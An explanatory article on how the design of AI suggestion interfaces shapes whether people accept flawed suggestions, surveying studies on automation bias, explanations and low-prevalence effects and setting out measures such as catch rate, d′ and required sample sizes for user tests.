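# How the design of suggestion interfaces affects what people accept from AI systems

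## Why people accept wrong suggestions

A suggestion interface is the part of a software system where an AI model offers an output, called a suggestion, and a person accepts, edits or rejects it. A suggestion may be a line of code, a paragraph, a diagnosis or an action such as deleting a file. For example, a code editor may show a grey completion at the cursor, and a hospital system may mark a region on a scan for a radiologist to look at. Some suggestions are flawed, meaning wrong or harmful for the task.

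The number of flawed suggestions depends on the model, but how many of them people accept depends partly on the interface. Its designer decides whether suggestions appear immediately or only after the person has tried the task, how many appear together, and what accompanies them, such as an explanation, a source or a statement of confidence. The designer also decides what the person must do before accepting a suggestion, which may be a single keystroke or a step that makes them think, wait or answer first (forced deliberation).

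A programmer who sees 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them flawed, and accepts them all is right 95% of the time but adds 50 defects to the program. Accepting a flawed suggestion is called overreliance, and rejecting a sound one is called underreliance. An interface can easily reduce one error by increasing the other. A programmer who rejected everything would avoid all 50 defects but gain nothing from the tool. So a design that makes people accept fewer suggestions does not necessarily make them better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones.

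### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, was a problem before language models existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it from aviation and monitoring work, in which people either overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it or act on incorrect advice. With code completion, the main risk is acting on incorrect advice. A tool that flags bugs can also lead programmers to overlook problems if they stop reading the lines it left unmarked.

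People can do worse with a mostly correct aid than with none. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), an early experiment, compared people in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who flew without it did better. The participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic simulator, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), so the result is weak evidence of the size of the effect in trained pilots.

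Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on later judgement. Psychologists described it in the 1970s, and it occurs with or without a computer. An AI system's suggestion can anchor people even when they edit it. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, cites a 2023 experiment in which people wrote advertisements with a language model as ghostwriter. The model's first drafts strongly influenced them, and the finished advertisements were less varied. Anchoring is hard to separate from deference to the computer, since a doctor who keeps a wrong diagnosis suggested by the computer may be doing either. It is also unclear what makes the two effects worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of both in computational pathology, describes conflicting findings even on time pressure.

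### Two accounts of overreliance

On one account, people accept wrong suggestions because they act on a general impression of a system instead of examining each output. Language models make this easy to do. Passi and colleagues note that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of an output as signs of its accuracy, and a wrong answer from a language model usually reads as smoothly as a right one. For example, in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, some participants with high overall trust in chatbots accepted answers unchecked although fact-checking tools were available, or "checked" an answer by asking the same chatbot again.

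The rival account is that overreliance is a choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, often unconsciously. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reduces the choice to three actions: solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the answer and make the effort to verify it.

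The programmer's case shows how reasonable overreliance can look on this account. Suppose that a check takes 30 seconds and always reveals a flaw. Checking all 1,000 suggestions takes a little over eight hours and finds 50 flaws, which comes to ten minutes per flaw. If a flaw that slips through costs five minutes to repair later, checking everything wastes time. If it costs an afternoon, not checking is foolish. In general a check pays when

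p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the suggestion is flawed, L is the loss from accepting a flawed one and c is the cost of the check. With p at 0.05 and c at 30 seconds, L must exceed 600 seconds.

The formula also connects the two accounts, because nobody knows p for the suggestion on the screen and people use their general impression of the system instead. A programmer who believes that only one suggestion in 200 is flawed will not find a check worthwhile unless they expect a flaw to lose them more than 100 minutes. If people accept wrong suggestions mainly because checking takes too much effort, easier checks should help at once, whatever people believe about the system. But easier checks will do little if impressions matter more, and designers would then need to change those beliefs.

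In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared beside a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker marked the value correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the values themselves and included seeded flaws, which are errors inserted on purpose to test whether people catch them.

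Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggested one as incorrect. They rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones, as expected if people accept suggestions to save effort. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so accuracy was similar (68% with the requirement, 66% without). The extra typing made suggestions more work to reject, but not to check. Designers who ask for a reason or a replacement with every rejection should expect the same result. A bonus for the most accurate workers had no effect. This is only weak evidence against the effort explanation, since the bonus was 75 pence and only the top tenth could win it.

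Three flawed suggestions at the start did not make workers warier afterwards. But attitudes to AI, which some workers had reported in a survey at least a week earlier, predicted performance better than any demographic factor, and people who viewed AI favourably accepted more flawed suggestions. This is only a correlation, because an experimenter can't assign attitudes, and fewer than half of the workers had taken the survey. Still, it suggests that the impressions of AI workers already had affected what they accepted. Perhaps the early flaws had so little effect because workers who missed them didn't know the suggestions were wrong. Feedback seems to change this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded people of false answers to scientific reasoning questions, but when participants had outside feedback, a model's persuasiveness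 came to depend on how accurate it had been with that person, though the adjustment was far from perfect.

Beck and colleagues also found that workers caught 82% of the flaws that looked like typing errors, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Neither account fits this result well. Some people who miss a flaw are willing to check but lack the knowledge to do it.

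### What explanations do

Explanations are a good way to test the two accounts. If people act on a general impression, a fluent explanation should make the system look competent and raise acceptance of both sound and flawed suggestions. If they weigh the effort of checking, an explanation should help when it makes a flaw quicker to find and otherwise have no effect.

Much of the evidence looks like the first pattern. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports studies in which 1,626 people judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that blindly following it would not be the best strategy. All the assisted groups saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation,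 which was highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On beer reviews, people scored 89% without them and 88% with highlights for the AI's chosen answer. Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's chosen answer made people about five points more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were obvious to a human reader.

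Findings for language models are similar to those for earlier systems. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no factual questions in August 2024, along with answers from a fictitious language model that was wrong half the time. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam to high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem themselves. The AI in this study was also wrong half the time.

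| Experiment | What accompanied the answer | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| | explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| | links to sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| | explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| | reasons for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| | the model's reasoning trace | 54.0% | 75.0% |
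| | reasons for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

In both experiments, a one-sided explanation raised acceptance of sound and flawed suggestions alike. The rise for flawed suggestions was small, and in the second experiment it is also uncertain. With 25 people per condition and four flawed answers each, the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% amounts to about four judgements. Source links and arguments on both sides each lowered acceptance of flawed suggestions and raised acceptance of sound ones. Both give the reader a way to find faults. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the benefit, and participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time.

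Five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in total, give the clearest support for the idea that people accept wrong suggestions because checking them takes effort. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, and whenever its answer was wrong, the path ran through a wall. Participants in those conditions could therefore catch a wrong answer by following the path, without solving the maze themselves.

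The line showing the AI's path reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 cells) but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones (10 by 10 and 25 by 25). The proposed reason is that checking the line takes about as long as solving a small maze, but much less time than solving a large one. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right" and so on), which people had to trace onto the maze step by step, did no better than no explanation. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a flawed suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version. Raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze also reduced overreliance. In the last study, people gave up more pay to keep the explanation when the maze was harder, and more for highlights than for written directions.

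These results show that explanations can do more than persuade. They do not show that general impressions of the AI are unimportant, because the researchers deliberately excluded them by withholding the AI's accuracy, giving no feedback during the main task and avoiding any humanlike description of the system. Every wrong answer also came with an explanation that contained a visible error. Real explanations offer no such guarantee, since a language model can support a wrong answer with a coherent argument that has no visible error.

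Later work mostly supports the idea that the benefit of an explanation depends on what it lets people check. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a large benefit on LSAT questions. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only its answer rejected it and found the right one 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for those who also saw an explanation from a language model. Agreement with correct answers also rose, from 62.5% to 89.2%. On visual pattern puzzles, explanations from a language model did not improve accuracy over the answer alone. In a separate study of such puzzles, these explanations and heatmaps made people more confident but not more accurate. This is likely because readers can test a verbal argument by reading it, but have to compare a verbal account of a visual pattern with the picture, as with the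 written maze directions. The size of the gain on LSAT questions is uncertain, because the groups had only 20 people each and Bansal and colleagues had found no such benefit from expert-written explanations on LSAT questions.

A fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is consistent with this. Explanations did not increase overreliance, and 64% of participants opened both available evidence passages for every claim. Because the evidence was easy to reach, people used it to recognize when persuasive explanations were misleading.

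A paragraph describing what suggested code does resembles the written maze directions, because the programmer has to compare it with the code line by line, and it may describe what the code was meant to do rather than what it does. A failing test that points to the offending line is closer to the highlighted path through the wall. No experiment described here compared the two for code, but the maze results are a reason to do so.

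### Rejecting good advice

People can also accept suggestions too rarely. Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025), in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, asked people with engineering training, most of them students, to choose the better of two jet engine brackets. Participants could rotate the brackets in 3D and compare their weight and deformation under load, and a simulated model suggested one of the two. In the first experiment, run in 2021 with 33 people, the suggestion was right in 71% of the cases that had a better answer, but the typical participant followed it in only 57%. In a second experiment in 2023, with 57 people and manufacturing time as a third criterion, the typical participant followed it in 62%.

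The first experiment's median participant chose correctly 83% of the time when the suggestion was flawed and 73% of the time when it was sound. As an illustration, if the programmer chose correctly at the same rates, they would reject about 40 of the 50 flawed suggestions, but also more than 250 of the 950 sound ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a flaw would do.

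The same people were far more compliant when neither bracket was better overall, which made the model's suggestion arbitrary. In the first experiment they followed it 78% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With the third criterion, the effect vanished (45% without an explanation, 44% with one). Saving effort could account for the first result, since a close trade-off is tiring to judge, but it doesn't easily account for the second, because the third criterion should have made the judgement harder still. The explanation, an example of a similar bracket that the model would also have suggested, made no detectable difference to any of the choices.

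Some of the rejected advice that was counted as good may not have been good. Nandy and colleagues gave every criterion equal weight when they scored the designs, but several participants put strength first because the part was going on an aircraft. Similarly, a programmer might reject correct code because the team avoids the library it calls, and an experimenter with a fixed answer key would record that as an error.

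## Measuring whether users catch flawed suggestions

To find out whether an interface helps people catch errors, a tester must know whether each suggestion was flawed and whether the person accepted it. The tester can then calculate three rates.

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted ÷ all suggestions shown

catch rate = flawed suggestions not accepted ÷ flawed suggestions shown

false rejection rate = sound suggestions rejected ÷ sound suggestions shown

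When a programmer edits a flawed completion, a study should count the flaw as caught only if the edit removes it. An edit that only renames a variable, for example, leaves the flaw in and should count as acceptance.

The acceptance rate is the easiest to collect, because a usage log records it even when nobody knows which suggestions were flawed. For the same reason it reveals little about errors. It depends on both of the other rates and on p, the share of suggestions that are flawed:

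acceptance rate = 1 − [p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false rejection rate]

Suppose a programmer sees 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them flawed, and accepts 88.5% of the total. The 115 rejections could include all 50 flawed suggestions and 65 sound ones. But if the programmer rejected suggestions at random, only about six of the 115 would be flawed.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three criteria for an excessive acceptance rate. The rate may count as excessive if it exceeds the system's accuracy, or if people accept flawed suggestions more often than sound ones. On the third and strictest criterion, it is excessive if people accept flawed suggestions on tasks they would have got right alone more often than they accept sound ones on tasks they would have got wrong. The programmer who rejects at random accepts about 44 flawed suggestions but meets neither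 of the first two criteria, because their acceptance rate of 88.5% is below the system's 95% accuracy and they accept sound and flawed suggestions equally often.

### Comparing answers before and after advice

In many experiments, people answer alone, then see the AI's answer and can revise their own. Researchers can then see what the advice changed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the common measures, which the table below describes in words. Schemmer and colleagues proposed the last two measures in the table in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines them case by case.

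| Measure | Count these | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's | all answers |
| Switch fraction | answers changed to match the AI's | initial disagreements with the AI |
| Accuracy after disagreement | correct final answers after an initial disagreement | initial disagreements with the AI |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | wrong first answers that became right after correct advice | wrong first answers followed by correct advice |
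| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first answers kept despite wrong advice | right first answers followed by wrong advice |

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice, (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial). Someone who first guesses 100, hears 140 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.75. Like the agreement and switch fractions, this number doesn't measure whether the advice was good or bad.

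RAIR and RSR do depend on who was right. On a yes-or-no question, RSR is the catch rate among flawed suggestions that contradicted a right first answer, and 1 − RAIR is the false rejection rate among sound suggestions that contradicted a wrong one. A designer needs both, because one can improve while the other gets worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The uncertainty ranges were wide, from almost no difference to more than 20% for RSR and more than 30% for RAIR.

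Definitions of overreliance also vary between studies, and the choice of denominator can change a result greatly. For example, suppose a person answers 100 questions and the AI is wrong on 20 of them. On five of those 20, the person had already made the same mistake. On the other 15, they began with the right answer but switched to the AI's wrong one six times. They accepted 11 of 20 flawed suggestions, so overreliance as defined here is 55%. But some researchers count only the six switches and divide them by all initial disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. With 30 disagreements in total, overreliance would be 20%.

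*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed standard for measuring reliance. Ten measured only whether the final decision followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice, ten used RAIR and RSR, and two measured whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. A designer comparing two published overreliance figures should therefore check the denominator of each.

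In 20 of the 22 experiments, people answered before they saw the advice. That first answer makes it possible to calculate RAIR and RSR, but it also makes people think about the problem first, which many products don't require. A code editor, for example, typically shows a completion before the programmer has written the line. For such a product, a test in which people answer first may overestimate how often users catch flawed suggestions. The alternative is to show suggestions exactly as the product would and have a separate group do the same tasks without AI for comparison.

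### Rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one

On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects the wrong answer has the right one. The same was true in an experiment in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), where people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission and an automated aid recommended one. When there are more options, as on the LSAT questions that Cohen and colleagues used, participants could reject the AI's wrong answer and still pick a different wrong one. They would then count as catching the flaw, although their final answer was no better.

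Catching a flawed suggestion doesn't guarantee a correct result, especially in code, where a programmer who rejects a completion still has to write the line. A tester should therefore report both the catch rate and the share of tasks that end correctly. A low catch rate points to a problem with how the interface shows suggestions. If the catch rate is high but many tasks still end incorrectly, people probably need help fixing the flaws they catch.

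People can also make the right decision for the wrong reason. To account for this, Gegoff and colleagues asked participants whether the aid's supporting information was accurate, as well as which vehicle to send. Sometimes the information contained an error that did not affect the recommendation, and participants who accepted the right vehicle without noticing the error got no credit. In a code editor, the tester could ask people who reject a completion to mark the faulty line.

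### Telling suggestions apart and being suspicious

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, provides separate measures of how well people distinguish sound suggestions from flawed ones and how readily they reject suggestions in general.

The theory assumes that every suggestion leaves the person with some amount of doubt. Flawed suggestions raise more doubt on average, but some of them look fine and some sound ones look odd. The person rejects a suggestion when the doubt passes a threshold. The distance between the average doubt for flawed and for sound suggestions, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). At a d′ of 0, the person can't tell them apart at all. The position of the threshold is called c. At a c of 0, the person misses flaws as often as they reject sound suggestions, and a positive c means that they are reluctant to reject. The formulas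 are

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Now suppose that programmers try two interfaces on the same 1,000 suggestions.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 40% | 64% |
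| False rejection rate | 10% | 25% |
| Flaws let through | 30 | 18 |
| Sound suggestions rejected | 95 | about 238 |
| Acceptance rate | 88.5% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| c | 0.77 | 0.16 |

For A, d′ is −0.25 − (−1.28), and for B it is 0.36 − (−0.67). Both come to about 1.03. B's users are more suspicious than A's but no better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. An interface whose users caught 64% of flaws and rejected only 10% of sound suggestions would have a d′ of 1.64.

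B's users catch 12 more flaws than A's but also reject about 143 more sound suggestions, or roughly 12 for each extra flaw caught. Whether this reduces defects overall depends on what they do after a rejection. Suppose users replace every suggestion they reject and get 20% of the replacements wrong. A's users would end up with about 53 defects (30 accepted flaws and 23 mistakes of their own), and B's users with about 72 (18 accepted flaws and 54 mistakes of their own). Accepting every suggestion would have left only 50. B leaves fewer defects than A only if programmers get less than about 8% of their replacements wrong. This calculation assumes that all replacements are equally error-prone, but people may struggle most where the AI also failed.

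The remedies for a low d′ and a high c differ. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong. Whether people can access and notice these cues mainly affects d′. How people interpret the cues also depends on their prior beliefs and on the consequences they expect from errors and interventions, which should mainly affect c. A warning that the AI makes mistakes will therefore tend to shift c, while a failing test shown beside the code can raise d′ by giving the programmer a new cue.

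Experiments suggest that poor discrimination is often the larger problem. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they rejected its answer 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. They mostly kept their first answer in both cases, and these averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4. In the four datasets where the AI also explained its answers, there was no clear overall change in d′ or c.

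*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring lost payoff. It compares people's actual score with two benchmarks. The first is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses, case by case, between the person's own answer and the AI's. The second is the score of the same decision-maker when forced to follow the AI as often as real people did, but on the best-chosen cases. The difference between the two benchmarks is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. The difference between the second benchmark and people's actual score is the loss from following the AI on the wrong cases. To put both losses on one scale, the paper divides them by the ideal decision-maker's gain over always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.

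They applied this to the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a design that only reduced trust in the AI would have helped very little. The ideal decision-maker in this calculation benefits from hindsight, which inflates the loss from following the AI on the wrong questions, but a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

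A combined score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people catch wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice that draws on several kinds of data, explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The paper cautions against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

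d′ has limits of its own. The formulas assume that doubt about sound and flawed suggestions follows bell curves of equal width. If that is wrong, a mere change of threshold can look like a change in discrimination. Testers can check by asking people to rate how likely each suggestion is to be flawed, then calculating the two rates at several cut-offs. They should always publish the catch rate and false rejection rate alongside d′.

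Small counts are a more common problem. If someone sees two flawed suggestions and catches both, their catch rate is 100% and d′ is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, handles such cases by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. Two out of two becomes 2.5 out of 3, or 83%, whereas another common rule gives 75%. With so few flaws, the choice of rule changes that person's d′ by about 0.3, so it is better to analyse everyone's responses together in one statistical model than to calculate d′ separately for each person.

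### Threshold shifts in an experiment

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested whether the design of an interface moves the threshold even when accuracy stays the same. They analysed data from 290 people in the UK, who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The puzzles included words that suggested false themes. Each person did ten training puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without it. The researchers generated the AI's output in advance with GPT-4 and adjusted it to be right 70% of the time.

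One group worked without AI. Three groups saw a recommendation; one saw it alone, one saw it with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one had tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, a design that Benk and Miller call hypothesis-driven.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did d′, which measures how well people could tell whether a theme was present. But all three groups that saw recommendations had a lower threshold (c) for deciding that a theme was present. Compared with the group without AI, c was 0.19 lower for a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with an explanation and 0.21 lower with exploration tools. In the hypothesis-driven group, c was 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. That group took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for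 the recommendation alone.

The baseline threshold in their model was high, at 1.16. If d′ were 1, lowering the threshold by 0.34 would raise the share of true themes people recognise from about 25% to 37%, and the share of false ones they accept from about 5% to 9%. The extra correct answers could offset the extra mistakes, leaving accuracy about the same. But in forensic work, which inspired the task, a false match may do far more harm than a missed one.

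Participants who knew more about this kind of task tended to have a higher d′, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift, but their study used lay participants, and they call for tests with experts.

A "hit" in this experiment meant recognising a theme, not catching an AI error. A lower threshold therefore means that people needed less evidence to say a theme was present, but not necessarily that they accepted more flawed suggestions, because the AI's errors could include missed themes as well as false ones. Thresholds fell between training and testing in the groups that saw a recommendation alone or with an explanation, but not in the group without AI or the hypothesis-driven group. Each phase had only ten puzzles, so this is weak evidence of a lasting habit. The experiment does show that measuring accuracy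 alone can miss a change in the kinds of error people make.

### Building a test

The most direct test is to prepare a set of suggestions, put flaws in some of them and randomly assign people to interfaces. In a code editor, a flaw might be a completion with a reversed comparison. Everyone should see the same suggestions, because a live model might give one group errors that are easier to catch.

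Seeded flaws should resemble the errors the model makes. Workers in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues caught flaws that looked like typing errors far more often than subtler ones, so a tester who seeded only typing errors would greatly overestimate how many flaws users catch with the interface. A good source of seeds is the model's past mistakes, sampled in proportion to how often each kind occurs. Someone also has to check the supposedly sound suggestions, or users who reject one for a real flaw that the testers missed will be counted as making a false rejection.

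One group should do the same tasks without AI, because people would have made some of the errors that appear to come from the AI anyway. If users of interface A accept 30 of 50 flawed completions, but programmers working alone get 15 of those 50 tasks wrong, the suggestions added at least 15 errors, not 30. Comparing against this group also shows how many errors the sound suggestions prevent.

Without a group that does the task unaided, a test can compare interfaces but can't show whether any of them is better than no aid. Gegoff and colleagues name the lack of such a group as a limitation of their experiment, which had 193 participants and compared an aid that was right 65% of the time with one that was right 90% of the time. In an earlier experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still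 fewer than people who did the task manually. Comparing only the two levels of reliability would not have revealed the second result.

Results from the group without AI also show whether the task suits the research question. In a 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, which is hardly better than guessing. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that always following the AI would have beaten people's actual performance in almost every condition. Such a task can't show how to combine human and AI judgement, because the human judgement adds almost nothing.

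Participants should be people who would use the product. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. Someone who lacks the knowledge to recognise a flaw may miss it under any interface, so a test with novices can hide the benefit of a useful design. But testers shouldn't assume that professionals will do well. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) reports experimental results suggesting that physicians may also find an AI system's malfunctions hard to detect.

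Stakes are harder to reproduce. A programmer who accepts a flawed suggestion at work may spend an afternoon fixing it, while a participant in a test loses nothing unless the tester arranges it. Testers can make participants keep working with whatever they accepted, so that flaws cause trouble later in the session, and pay them for a program that works. They can also choose work that already has consequences. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026) examines the grading of student work, partly because grades matter to students.

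### Rare flaws

How often suggestions are flawed can change what people catch. A tester who wants results quickly will be tempted to make many suggestions flawed. In several of the explanation experiments described earlier, the AI was wrong 20% to 50% of the time, while in the programmer's example only 5% of suggestions are flawed.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) summarises a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same pattern in simulated baggage screening, mammograms and driving hazards.

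*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence before reporting one. The average shift in this threshold was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, although small studies tended to report the biggest effects and may have inflated the average. People's ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) did not change consistently. Professionals such as radiologists did not differ significantly from novices. The shift was larger when people received feedback after every trial, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find.

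Reviewing suggestions differs from searching an image, but the effect also occurs when people classify one item at a time. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments from 2021 in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, participants missed an average of 51% of the cancerous ones. They received no feedback during the main task but knew the proportion in advance.

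At this level, taking the majority verdict of seven people left even more cancerous cells undetected, because a majority tends to repeat an error that most of its members make. The same would happen with interface A, whose users miss 60% of flaws. If three of them voted on each suggestion and made their mistakes independently, the majority would catch 35% of the flaws, compared with 40% for a single user.

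If flaws behave like rare targets, the same interface could produce both columns of the table above. In a test with many flaws, its users might catch 64% of them and reject 25% of sound suggestions. In daily use, where flaws are rare, the same people might catch 40% and reject 10%, with the same d′ of 1.03. A catch rate measured with frequent flaws is therefore likely to be higher than the rate in daily use. The d′ from such a test is probably a better guide, although Caruso and colleagues expect it to vary between individual studies. Researchers could compare several designs on d′ with frequent flaws, then measure the catch rate of the best one at a realistic flaw rate.

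An experiment by Gegoff and colleagues provides mixed evidence that people catch a smaller share of an AI aid's errors when the aid is more reliable. When the aid showed in detail how it calculated its scores, people rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid and 65% from the more reliable one. When it showed less detail, reliability made no detectable difference. At most 12 of the 120 trials with the more reliable aid contained an error, so each person's rejection rate for that aid was based on few wrong recommendations. Participants also learned after every trial whether the aid had been right, which users of real products seldom do.

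Seeding flaws into everyday work can help measure whether people catch them, but evidence that it also keeps people alert is mixed. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 20% of the unlabelled cells were always cancerous. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the cells they received feedback on were cancerous than when 20% were. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting extra test cases into a simulated screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn.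 Frequent seeds may make people more suspicious without making them better at judging what is flawed, and they distort any measurement of normal behaviour.

### Long series of tasks

People's behaviour can also change during a test. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options. An AI's prediction appeared above each biography and was right 80% of the time. The researchers divided the tasks into ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong prediction in each, to track overreliance over the course of the test.

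Overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points between the first block and the last. People also agreed with the AI more often and spent less time on each task. Either tiredness or growing trust could explain this. Some participants therefore did the blocks in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. If tiredness were the cause, these breaks should have limited the rise. The results were unclear. Overreliance still rose among people who had breaks and saw explanations, but fell slightly among those who had breaks without explanations. Some participants found so many sessions annoying, so the breaks may not have made the work less tiring. With about 12 people per condition, the differences between groups are uncertain.

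The upward trend still matters for testing, because a short trial may show only how people treat a new tool and not one they have used for weeks. Benk and Miller's participants did 20 puzzles, and the workers in the emissions experiment saw ten tables. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day will make many more decisions. A tester should spread seeded flaws evenly over the series, as Zhang and colleagues did, and compare the early and late catch rates. If the rate is still falling at the end, the average overstates how many flaws people would catch in longer use. Extending the test over several working days is better than running one very long session, where testers can mistake the effects of tiredness for habit.

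### How many people a test needs

Rare flaws and long series make tests expensive, so it helps to calculate the size in advance. Suppose that the current interface has a catch rate of 40% and the designer wants to detect a rise to 55%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none (5% significance). The number of independent flawed trials needed for each interface is

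n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. Here n is 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 170. To detect a rise to only 45%, a tester would need nine times as many.

Trials by the same person are not independent, because a careful person tends to catch most flaws and a careless one few. If r is the correlation between two flawed trials by the same person and m is the number of flawed suggestions that each person sees, then

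people per interface = n × [1 + (m − 1) × r] ÷ m

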